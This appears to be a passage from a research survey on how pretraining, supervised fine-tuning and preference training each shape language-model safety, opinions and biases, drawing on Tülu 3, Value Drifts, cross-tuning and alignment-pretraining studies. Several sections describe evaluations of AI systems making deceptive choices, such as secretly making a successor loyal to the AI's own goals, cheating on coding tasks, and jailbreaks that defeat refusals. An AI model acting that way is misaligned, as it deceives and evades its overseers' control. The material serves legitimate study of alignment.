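The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts. Of these, 7,473 came from the training questions of GSM8K and 7,500 from those of MATH, a set of competition problems. The other 14,973 were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct answer received a reward of 10, a wrong answer received 0, and an answer that exceeded the length limit received a penalty of 10. For the 8B model, the team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and released the one that did best on mathematics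 and instruction-following.

The safety examples are in the SFT and DPO data. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain direct requests and jailbreak attempts, some harmful and some harmless but suspicious-looking. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply fulfil, including incomplete questions, questions without an answer and requests that treat the model as a human being. An open recipe is no more neutral than a closed one. If Tülu 3 denies having feelings, the CoCoNot responses may have trained it to. A researcher cannot assume that a model without this training would do the same, but can read those responses.

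The final training runs for the 8B model took about 860 GPU-hours, according to figures from Lambert and colleagues, and many university groups can afford that. Ai2 adapted the SFT mixture for OLMo 2 and kept the same order of stages in Olmo 3. In *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the Tülu 3 framework to post-train their own 7-billion-parameter base model. They trained one version on the Tülu 3 data and another on a different public collection, Infinity Instruct, and released both. Researchers can thus compare two documented procedures on a base model whose pretraining data are also public.

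### Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3

Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct assistants come from the same base models as Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues gave both the same six safety tests and scored them by the percentage of appropriate responses. An appropriate response refuses a harmful request or, in XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, answers a harmless one.

| Safety test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B |
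|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 98.5 | 81.3 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 45.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 78.8 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 88.3 |

If Meta started from the checkpoint it released, pretraining cannot explain the differences of 12 and 17 points on HarmBench. A third assistant built from the Llama 3.1 base model, Nous Research's Hermes 3 70B, has an average safety score of only 57.9. The same network has therefore produced assistants that average 57.9, 76.5 and 88.3 on safety, depending on who post-trained it.

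The differences vary with model size. At 405 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 have almost the same average, 86.8 and 86.7. On Do-Anything-Now, which wraps harmful requests in jailbreak templates, Tülu 3 leads by 17 points at 8B and trails by 12 at 70B. Someone who tested only the 8B models would conclude that Ai2's procedure protects better against these jailbreaks. The reversal may come from an interaction between the procedures and the base models. But Meta may have trained its 8B and 70B models differently, and Ai2 changed its learning rates and preference pairs between sizes.

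Some of Tülu 3's lead probably comes from overlap between its development and the safety tests. Its training data include material from the two projects that produced WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, and the team had all six safety tests available while it developed the recipe. The team held back another group of tests until the models were finished, but none of these concern safety.

Tülu 3 8B outscores Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the development tests, averaging 65.1 to 62.9, but trails it on the held-back tests, 34.2 to 36.4. The same reversal happens at 70B. Meta may have used some of the held-back tests in its own development, so the reversal does not prove that Ai2 tuned its recipe too closely to the development tests. It is still a reason to expect Tülu 3's safety lead to be smaller on unfamiliar tests.

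Comparing the pair also helps interpret results that seem to reflect pretraining. On PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure people and things, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 20.2 and Tülu 3 8B scores 29.1. Both models probably learned most of what they know about these subjects in the same pretraining, so the gap is more likely to reflect how post-training affected recall, willingness to guess or answer format. The gap disappears at 70B, where the models score 46.4 and 46.5. A researcher who had only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might have underestimated what its base model knew.

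### Tracing opinions to the fine-tuning data

In the Llama comparison, one of the two post-training procedures is still hidden. If both are public, researchers can also search the training data for the source of a difference between models. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this for opinions on contested topics.

They fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, separately on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and they used 255,751 English examples from it. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 examples written by people. They used 46,801 of the generated examples. Each run made three passes through its dataset.

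The team measured the model's opinions with 550 questions selected from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. They chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and immigration. One question was whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". The model wrote five answers to each question at every saved checkpoint.

GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers used the probability it gave to each label, so an ambiguous answer could count partly as neutral and partly as support. For every topic, they averaged these probabilities over all answers, giving three numbers that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93 per cent of 25,000 cases.

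Bhatia and colleagues call the change in one of these numbers between the start and end of a stage its drift:

drift = average probability at the end − average probability at the start.

They also measured the share of the training steps that a number needed to come close to its highest or lowest value.

In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on WildChat raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised support by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16. The other models and topics followed the same general pattern. These shifts match the datasets, where 72.3 per cent of WildChat's examples on related subjects were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

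The rise on WildChat was nearly complete after 9 per cent of training. With three passes through the data, that is about 69,000 examples, more than a full pass through Alpaca, so the rise was less sudden than it sounds. The team saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 of roughly 6,000 steps, so they could hardly have detected the change much earlier.

Opinions in the base model are hard to measure because a rambling or irrelevant answer may count as neutral. This does not affect the comparison between the datasets, since both runs started from the same network. The WildChat version's share of neutral answers was 0.37 higher than the Alpaca version's. A finished chat model can be even-handed about immigration even if its base model was not.

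Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, SimPO (a variant without the frozen copy of the starting network) and PPO (the reinforcement learning method that Tülu 3 uses for RLVR, here with a learned reward model). They conclude that preference training changed the models' values little or not at all, but their figures are more mixed. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, and PPO by 0.20. All three methods also lowered the neutral share on abortion, immigration and climate change, by 0.05 to 0.24. SFT had the larger effect, but some of these changes are more than half the size of SFT's.

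They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. They used the supporting answers as the preferred ones in one set of runs and the opposing answers in another.

| Change in support for immigration | DPO | SimPO | PPO |
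|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.11 |
| Contrasting answers, support preferred | +0.53 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

The DPO results fit the explanation very well, but the SimPO and PPO results do not. SimPO and PPO changed the model's support less with the contrasting answers than with ordinary pairs, perhaps because the new dataset was one-sixth the size. When opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did not make that its main position.

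Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods to their objectives. PPO, for instance, penalises drifting from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. But they list a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for DPO, twenty times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the other two methods, and this may explain some of DPO's larger effect.

### Supervised fine-tuning alone in Gemini

In 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a related experiment on much larger models. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining, fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data and compared the results with the production models. Outsiders cannot repeat this, because Google has released neither the pretrained models nor the data.

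The team used several kinds of test:

- Single prompts posed dilemmas in which a model could make a misaligned choice. A grading model judged the choice and whether the model seemed aware of being tested.
- Safety benchmarks measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful.
- In a coding task, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and a grading model checked whether it cheated.
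- The team also ran 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and searched the models' reasoning and answers for unwanted behaviour.

The SFT-only models and the production models had very similar results across the tests, which the team had not expected. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning contribute little. They plan to try changing Gemini's behaviour at the SFT stage. They warn that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. They also expect many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts to be false alarms.

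The experiment measures the net effect of everything after SFT. To separate the contributions of pretraining and SFT, the team would also need results from the pretrained models. If earlier Gemini models wrote some of the SFT responses, their reinforcement learning would have indirectly shaped what the new models learned to imitate.

Bhatia and colleagues cite the Gemini result as a sign that their finding about values is part of a broader pattern in safety. Open models give this pattern less support. Tülu 3 8B's safety average fell from 93.1 after SFT to 85.5 at the end of training, while Olmo 3.1's rose by almost 15 points when Ai2 extended its reinforcement learning. SFT may well have most of the influence in Gemini, but a researcher studying another model family would have to check.

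### What open data inherit from closed models

Like Olmo 3, Zhao and colleagues' open assistant learned from DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned it on public collections of R1's reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. Many other open datasets contain answers from chat models whose post-training is secret, and a model trained to imitate those answers picks up some of the effects of that post-training.

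Models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the answers in about 435,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples, or 46 per cent of the total. GPT-4o wrote the solutions to about 220,000 mathematics problems, the responses to 29,980 precise instructions and new responses for the 50,000 WildGuardMix prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 34,999 Python programs, and the 100,000 WildChat conversations are with GPT-4. Some of the other datasets also contain text by language models. The two chat datasets that Lambert and colleagues describe as the work of volunteers and paid annotators supplied 16,632 examples, less than 2 per cent.

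The Tülu 3 team removed training responses that mention a model or its developer, so Tülu 3 is less likely to introduce itself as ChatGPT. This filter does not remove a particular way of hedging, a habit of agreeing with the user or a reluctance to take sides.

WildChat's neutrality may be an example. Bhatia and colleagues suggest it comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers that resemble refusals. If so, OpenAI's undisclosed training of GPT-3.5 helped determine what a Llama model tells people about immigration, even though neither Meta nor the researchers set out to teach it an opinion.

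The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it. WildChat and Alpaca also differ in their questions. People may have asked the chatbots about politics in ways that invite a balanced answer, while Alpaca's instructions may more often have asked for arguments in favour of something. A direct test would keep WildChat's questions, have several other models answer them and fine-tune the same base model on each set of answers. The dataset's name also doesn't identify the teacher, since WildChat includes conversations with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Tülu 3 uses only those with GPT-4.

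Preference data can pass on a closed model's preferences even when that model wrote none of the responses. GPT-4o chose which responses Tülu 3 should be trained to prefer. To test how much the choice of judge mattered, Lambert and colleagues had three GPT-4 models and two Llama 3.1 models rate the same 10,000 prompts and responses, then ran DPO on each set of ratings. The resulting assistants averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on the benchmarks, and their safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8. GPT-4o's particular preferences therefore seem to have little effect on the scores. But the experiment could not detect a preference shared by all five judges, whose developers all keep their post-training data private.

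Tülu 3 has a more direct link to Llama 3.1 Instruct, because Llama 3.1 models, presumably the chat versions, wrote some of the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. When one of those answers was preferred, DPO made Tülu 3 more likely to write something similar. A behaviour that both assistants share may therefore have come from Meta's hidden post-training through Ai2's open data, rather than from the base model. Differences between the two are safer evidence, because training on Llama's answers would tend to make them more alike.

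### Running a published recipe again

Repeating a recipe exactly is difficult, even with all the data and code. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a study of whether one can tell that a document was in a model's training data. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with several thousand added documents and used Ai2's own run without those documents as the control. They then put both models through OLMo 2's published post-training, which consists of SFT on a variant of the Tülu 3 data, followed by DPO and two rounds of RLVR.

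To keep the runs comparable, the researchers fixed the random seeds and the exact versions of the code and datasets. They also used hashes, short codes that change if a file changes, to compare the tokenizer files with the ones Ai2 had logged for DPO. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, so a different version could give the network different input from the same data. The researchers also had to specify each checkpoint, because downloading the OLMo 2 1B base model by name gives a default version that differs from the endpoints of all three of Ai2's mid-training runs.

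Several differences from Ai2's procedure remained:

- Ai2's logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that it has not published.
- The names of Ai2's reinforcement learning runs give learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while its published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷. Banaei and colleagues followed the commands.
- One software package was no longer available in the required version, so they used the next one.
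- Their SFT run averaged the loss over the response tokens in each small batch, which was the default in their version of the code. Ai2's logged run added the losses up.

The last difference, in how the program combines losses, changes what the network learns most from. Suppose one small batch has 20 response tokens and another has 2,000. Adding up the losses weights every token equally, but averaging within each batch first gives a token in the short batch a hundred times the weight of one in the long batch. Refusals are often shorter than worked solutions, so averaging could give safety examples extra weight without any change to the data. Lambert and colleagues noticed a performance gap from this kind of averaging while developing Tülu 3, so they switched to adding the losses.

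Ai2's experiments also show roughly how much other details matter. An early SFT version of the model averaged between 51.6 and 53.0 on the benchmarks, depending on the chat template. Changing only the random seed hardly affected the 8B model, whose five SFT runs averaged between 59.8 and 60.1. The 70B model's three runs averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and Ai2 kept the best one. Someone who repeats the 70B recipe once could therefore get a model that scores more than two points lower than Ai2's without making a mistake.

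A researcher comparing a new model with Ai2's published assistant has to allow for all these differences. Banaei and colleagues avoided most of the problem by post-training the control model themselves too, with the same data, order, settings and seeds. Their averaged loss may have made both assistants different from Ai2's, but it applied equally to both. This let them measure how much of the effect of the added documents survived post-training. Before post-training, training on a document once in mid-training had raised the log-probability of its text by an average of 0.0221 per token, compared with a similar document that the model had not been trained on. The difference was 0.0155 after SFT and 0.0196 after DPO and RLVR, or 89 per cent of the original effect.

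## Giving different base models the same post-training

Researchers can run an open post-training recipe on several base models to create combinations that developers haven't released. Statisticians call a design crossed when every base model goes through every post-training procedure. In a crossed design, a developer's base model is no longer paired only with that developer's own post-training.

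A crossed design replaces the developer's undocumented post-training with the researcher's own. It measures how much the choice of base model matters when the post-training is known and the same for every model. It does not reveal what post-training the developer used, and the developer's chat model may behave differently from the models the researcher trained.

### Two base models and two datasets

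In a hypothetical example, a researcher fine-tunes base models A and B on datasets 1 and 2 and scores each resulting model for some bias.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | .50 | .40 | .45 |
| Base B | .20 | .14 | .17 |
| Mean | .35 | .27 | |

The base effect is the difference between the row means, .45 − .17 = .28. The data effect is the difference between the column means, .35 − .27 = .08. The interaction is the amount by which the data effect differs between the base models:

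(.50 − .40) − (.20 − .14) = .04.

If developers had released only A trained on dataset 1 and B trained on dataset 2, a researcher would see a single difference of .36 that combines the effect of the base model with the effect of the data.

Random variation between training runs limits what four cells can show. If the researcher trains three models per cell with different seeds, and the scores within a cell have a standard deviation of .05, the standard error of each cell mean is .05/√3, or about .03. Each main effect has the same standard error, because it is the difference between two averages of two cells each. The interaction adds and subtracts all four cell means without averaging, so its standard error is twice as large, about .06. The base effect is nearly ten times its standard error and the data effect nearly three times, but the interaction is smaller than its standard error. The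 researcher would need 25 runs per cell, or 100 models, to reduce the interaction's standard error to .02.

Researchers often want to say what share of the differences comes from the base model. One common measure compares squared effects:

base share = (base effect)² / [(base effect)² + (data effect)² + (interaction / 2)²].

Halving the interaction puts it on the same scale as the other two. In the example, the base model's share is 92 per cent.

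### Cross-tuning and cognitive biases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a crossed design, which they call cross-tuning, to study where cognitive biases come from. These biases are systematic departures from rational choice, familiar from research on people. In anchoring, for example, an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number.

Each test compares two versions of the same decision. In one version of an anchoring test, the model plays a manager who decides what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the change in wording shifts the model's answer in the same direction as it typically shifts people's. Thirty of the 32 biases came from a public benchmark with 1,000 test cases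 per bias, and the other two came from earlier work by the same group.

Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an early model from Ai2, and Google's T5-11B as base models. They chose this pair because the original assistants built from the two models had opposite biases on some tests. OLMo's assistant had been trained on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset with three seeds, which made twelve models.

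They then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points lay closer together when the models shared a base model or when they shared a dataset. For each model, the silhouette score is

s = (d_other − d_own) / max(d_other, d_own),

where d_own is its average distance from the other models in its group and d_other its average distance from the models in the other group. The average is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping means little.

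| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Clustering algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model worked better at both levels of detail, and it did at least as well as letting an algorithm form the groups. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning adjusts them only slightly.

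They checked this on six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. Grouping by base model again gave the higher silhouette, 0.096 against 0.014. This is encouraging, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so grouping by base model would have a one in ten chance of giving the highest silhouette even if the base model made no difference.

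### How much the base model explained

The silhouette scores are small even when models are grouped by base, which is the better grouping. Across the 32 biases, models with different bases were on average 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base. Models with different post-training datasets were on average 4 per cent further apart than models with the same dataset.

The formula for shares can also be applied directly to the mean scores that Itzhak and colleagues publish for each cell, with the squared effects summed over all 32 biases. The base model accounts for about 45 per cent of the total, the dataset for 30 per cent and the interaction for 25 per cent. Variation between seeds inflates all three sums. After subtracting the inflation implied by the published standard deviations, the shares are about 55 per cent for the base model, 27 for the dataset and 19 for the interaction.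 The base model is still the largest influence, but the dataset's influence is not minor, since almost half of the differences involve it, either alone or through the interaction.

The average also hides large differences between biases.

| Mean bias score | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

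The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, depends almost entirely on the base model, while loss aversion depends almost entirely on the dataset. Seed variation is unlikely to explain either pattern, because all six OLMo runs showed a stronger framing effect than any T5 run, and all six Tulu-2 runs had a higher loss aversion score than any Flan run.

Other biases were much less stable. OLMo's three runs on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who ran each combination of model and dataset only once could have reported a bias in either direction.

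"Pretraining" here covers several differences between the two base models. T5 reads its input with one part of the network and writes its answer with another, while OLMo uses a single network for both. They also differ in size, pretraining text and pretraining objective. The experiment cannot show which of these differences produced the base effect. Llama 2 and Mistral have more similar architectures, so the check on those models suggests that T5's unusual design is not the whole explanation.

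The two base models did not receive quite the same post-training either. Itzhak and colleagues kept the developers' original settings, which limited T5's answers to 128 tokens but gave OLMo a context of 2,048 tokens. Many of the longer replies in Tulu-2 would not fit within T5's limit. This may partly explain why the dataset visibly changed the overall pattern of biases in OLMo but hardly changed it in T5.

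The training was also lighter than a developer's. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They checked that their models gained at least 85 per cent of the original assistants' improvement on MMLU, a knowledge test. The biases carried over less fully. Google's own Flan-T5 scores 0.90 for in-group bias, a preference for members of one's own group, and 0.86 for status quo bias. The LoRA versions of T5 trained on Flan averaged 0.19 on both. If lighter training weakens the dataset's influence this much, it will also make the base model look more important than it is in ordinary assistants. The experiment also had no preference or reinforcement learning stage, which could have increased post-training's influence on the biases.

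A base effect can occur even if the base model didn't already show the behaviour. In a test of belief bias (how much a conclusion's plausibility affects judgements of logic), the OLMo and T5 base models scored 0.04 and −0.03. After fine-tuning on either dataset, OLMo scored about −0.2 and T5 about 0.1. The same training moved them in opposite directions, so their pretraining seems to have determined how they responded to it. Alternatively, the base models may have differed all along but both scored near zero because they weren't really attempting the task.

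### Changing only the text about AI

A researcher who can afford to pretrain base models can make them differ in one chosen respect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this to test whether a model learns to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then mid-trained on 50 billion more:

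- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, the team removed documents that matched a long list of terms related to AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data.
- The third model received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems choose harmful or deceptive actions.
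- The fourth received a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems face the same situations and behave well.

The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that offer an AI two courses of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The team based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions, with thousands for each. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

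All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO on data from Olmo 3's Instruct line. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

| Text about AI | Base model, told it is an AI | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant | After post-training, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
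| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 12% | 9% |

Aligned examples had a large effect, and most of it remained after post-training. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned examples was 36 points before post-training. Afterwards, it was 29 points with the similar prompt and 24 with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. The effect also extended to the textbook questions, where the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 40 per cent of the time and the one with aligned examples chose it 6 per cent of the time.

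This is good evidence that pretraining text can shape how an assistant answers such questions. The four models shared an architecture and a post-training procedure, so neither can explain a difference between them. But the questions are multiple-choice and ask what an AI would do, and the model never has to carry out the action. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AI systems choosing well may just be better at recognising the expected answer.

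The misaligned examples raised the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action from 45 to 51 per cent, as Tice and colleagues had predicted. After post-training, however, this model chose that action much less often than the unfiltered one. With the similar prompts, the same SFT and DPO lowered its rate by 24 points and the unfiltered model's by 4. This 20-point interaction is larger than the original effect of the examples and in the opposite direction. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would conclude that training on examples of misaligned AI makes a model better behaved.

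Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it, but this cannot be the full explanation because the timing of the examples also mattered. When they added misaligned examples only during mid-training, the misalignment rate was 67 per cent before post-training and 42 per cent afterwards with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, well above the unfiltered model's 34 per cent. Adding the examples in a short extra stage after mid-training gave rates of 74 and 43 per cent. The model trained on misaligned examples from the beginning also became markedly less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, even though its training data still included such examples, and the researchers could not explain why.

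### How many pretraining runs are enough

Each of these conditions had one pretraining run. A run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours including post-training, about 23 times as many as the final training runs for Tülu 3 8B. Tice and colleagues put the cost of a run at $35,000. The error bars cover only the variation across eight versions of each prompt.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured this kind of variation in smaller models. The researchers took base models with 1 billion parameters from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the SFT stage of Tülu 3 and a DPO stage, with two seeds, which produced 150 models. They then recorded how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests written to get around its safety training.

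The pretraining dataset explained 49 per cent of the variation in this rate, the particular pretraining run 32 per cent and the post-training seed 19 per cent. These shares are uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for the dataset's share runs from 12 to 70 per cent. A single model's rate estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, almost as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between datasets. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, 23 per cent of the time they ranked them in the reverse of the order given by the full set of models. Using three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the standard error to 2.0 points.

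Nobody has measured the variation between runs for Tice and colleagues' models. If it were similar, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 5 points. The benefit of aligned examples would be too large to attribute to chance, but the filtered model's 6-point advantage over the unfiltered one after post-training could easily be due to chance. The surprising 13-point advantage of the model trained with misaligned examples would be harder to explain that way, but still worth checking with another run.

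The jailbreak study also found that which requests a model failed to refuse depended more on the particular pretraining run than on the dataset. Two models from the same run had nearly identical patterns of failure, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for different runs on the same data and 0.78 for different data. Sharing only the initial weights or only the order of training data made no detectable difference. This is another reason to be careful with Itzhak and colleagues' clusters. Models with the same base share a pretraining run as well as its data, so some of their similarity may come from chance variation in that run.

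### When later stages change the result

The effect of the base model can also depend on where post-training stops. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from early in pretraining and trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each. One copy's tokens were ordinary web text, and another's were safety-related text, including harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT and DPO, with three seeds.

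After SFT, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO on a public preference dataset then lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32 points in the copy previously trained on web text and by 24 points in the one trained on safety text. A crossed experiment that ended with SFT, as Itzhak and colleagues' did, would have found no base effect here, because the copies differed only in how they responded to DPO.

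The same pattern appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. It depended on the safety text coming immediately before SFT, and it nearly disappeared when they added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on about 4 trillion. Developers train on trillions of tokens, so a small amount of safety text at the end may matter less in their models than in this experiment.

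Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, although many developers now end post-training with it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a report of preliminary experiments from March 2026, partly fills this gap. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

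On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the version with aligned documents did no better overall than the one with misaligned documents, and did worse on one benchmark. Both did at least as well as the version with neither. In agent tests, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether the model cheats, average scores did not differ significantly.

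OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' awkward result. The experiment does not prove that reinforcement learning erased the effect, because OpenAI also used a different base model, added the documents later and in smaller quantities, and had the models reason before answering. On the original questions, the scores of the model trained on aligned documents stayed level or fell only slightly during reinforcement learning. The fading seems to depend more on how much a test differs from the documents.

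### Why some studies credit pretraining and others fine-tuning

Itzhak et al. and Tice et al. stress the influence of pretraining. Bhatia et al., in their work on opinions, and Google DeepMind, in its Gemini experiment, attribute a much larger role to SFT. These findings need not conflict, because a factor's share of the influence depends on how widely the researchers varied it.

Suppose that, in the invented example, base B is replaced with base C, which scores .48 on dataset 1 and .36 on dataset 2. The base effect is now .03 and the data effect .11. The base model's share falls from 92 per cent to 7, and the dataset's rises from about 8 to 92. The datasets and base A's scores are the same as before, so the shares have changed only because the researcher chose a second base model that is more like the first.

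Itzhak and colleagues crossed two very different base models with two general instruction datasets, neither designed to teach or remove cognitive biases. This choice makes the base model likely to appear more important. Bhatia and colleagues also crossed base models with datasets, but their base models were fairly similar and their datasets contained clearly different positions on the measured topics, which makes the dataset likely to appear more important. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, so their experiment cannot show how much a different procedure would have mattered. The Gemini experiment didn't vary the pretraining or the SFT data, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

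In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied both factors in one experiment. They invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They mid-trained some models on documents about AI systems that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about AI systems that always choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 example decisions and tested it on cases where following the charter meant not choosing the cheapest crew.

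When the charter and the price agreed in all the examples, the models' choices depended on their mid-training. Versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after mid-training on charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time after mid-training on price documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), where two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

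Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter models now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the price models chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. A few examples of the tested decision outweighed the 190 million tokens of mid-training text that the charter models had read. Across three base models, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples generally had a larger effect than changing the amount of mid-training text, although most conditions were run only once.

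A researcher who used only the ambiguous examples would attribute the outcome almost entirely to mid-training, while one who also included the conflicting examples would attribute it mostly to fine-tuning. Each conclusion would be correct for the range of training data in that experiment.

The share also depends on which behaviour the researchers measure. In the cross-tuned models, it differed between framing and loss aversion. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test and found that post-training removed most of the base models' differences in traits such as Machiavellianism, while the differences on the misalignment questions largely remained. In the Baines experiment, the charter models with and without the conflicting examples talked about the charter in much the same way and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. Researchers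 who evaluated only the models' conversation would have concluded that fine-tuning made little difference, although it had reversed the models' decisions.

This limits what researchers can learn about released chat models from a crossed experiment. They can measure how much the choice between two public datasets matters, but they cannot know whether the undisclosed procedures of Google, Meta and Alibaba are as similar as Tulu-2 and Flan or as different as Baines and colleagues' two sets of examples. The degree of similarity may also vary from one behaviour to the next. Researchers therefore cannot simply apply a share estimated from public datasets to the differences between those companies' models.

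## Removing or adding one part of post-training

A crossed experiment replaces one whole post-training procedure with another. An ablation changes a single part and keeps the rest. If K is a documented recipe and a is one of its parts, such as a dataset or a stage, the effect of that part on base model i is

Y(i, K) − Y(i, K without a).

To measure the effect of one part of post-training, such as some of the data, the loss or a stage, researchers have to repeat the training with that part removed or changed, so they need the recipe. Other ablations need only the released weights. A researcher can suppress one pattern of activity inside a finished chat model, or scale down the entire change that post-training made to the weights. These methods work on models like Gemma and Llama, whose post-training data are secret, but they cannot show which data or stage was responsible for a behavior.

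### Leaving out a dataset

After settling on the SFT data for Tülu 3, Ai2 retrained the 8B model several times, leaving out one group of datasets each time. The persona data in the table are the problems and instructions that GPT-4o wrote from short descriptions of people.

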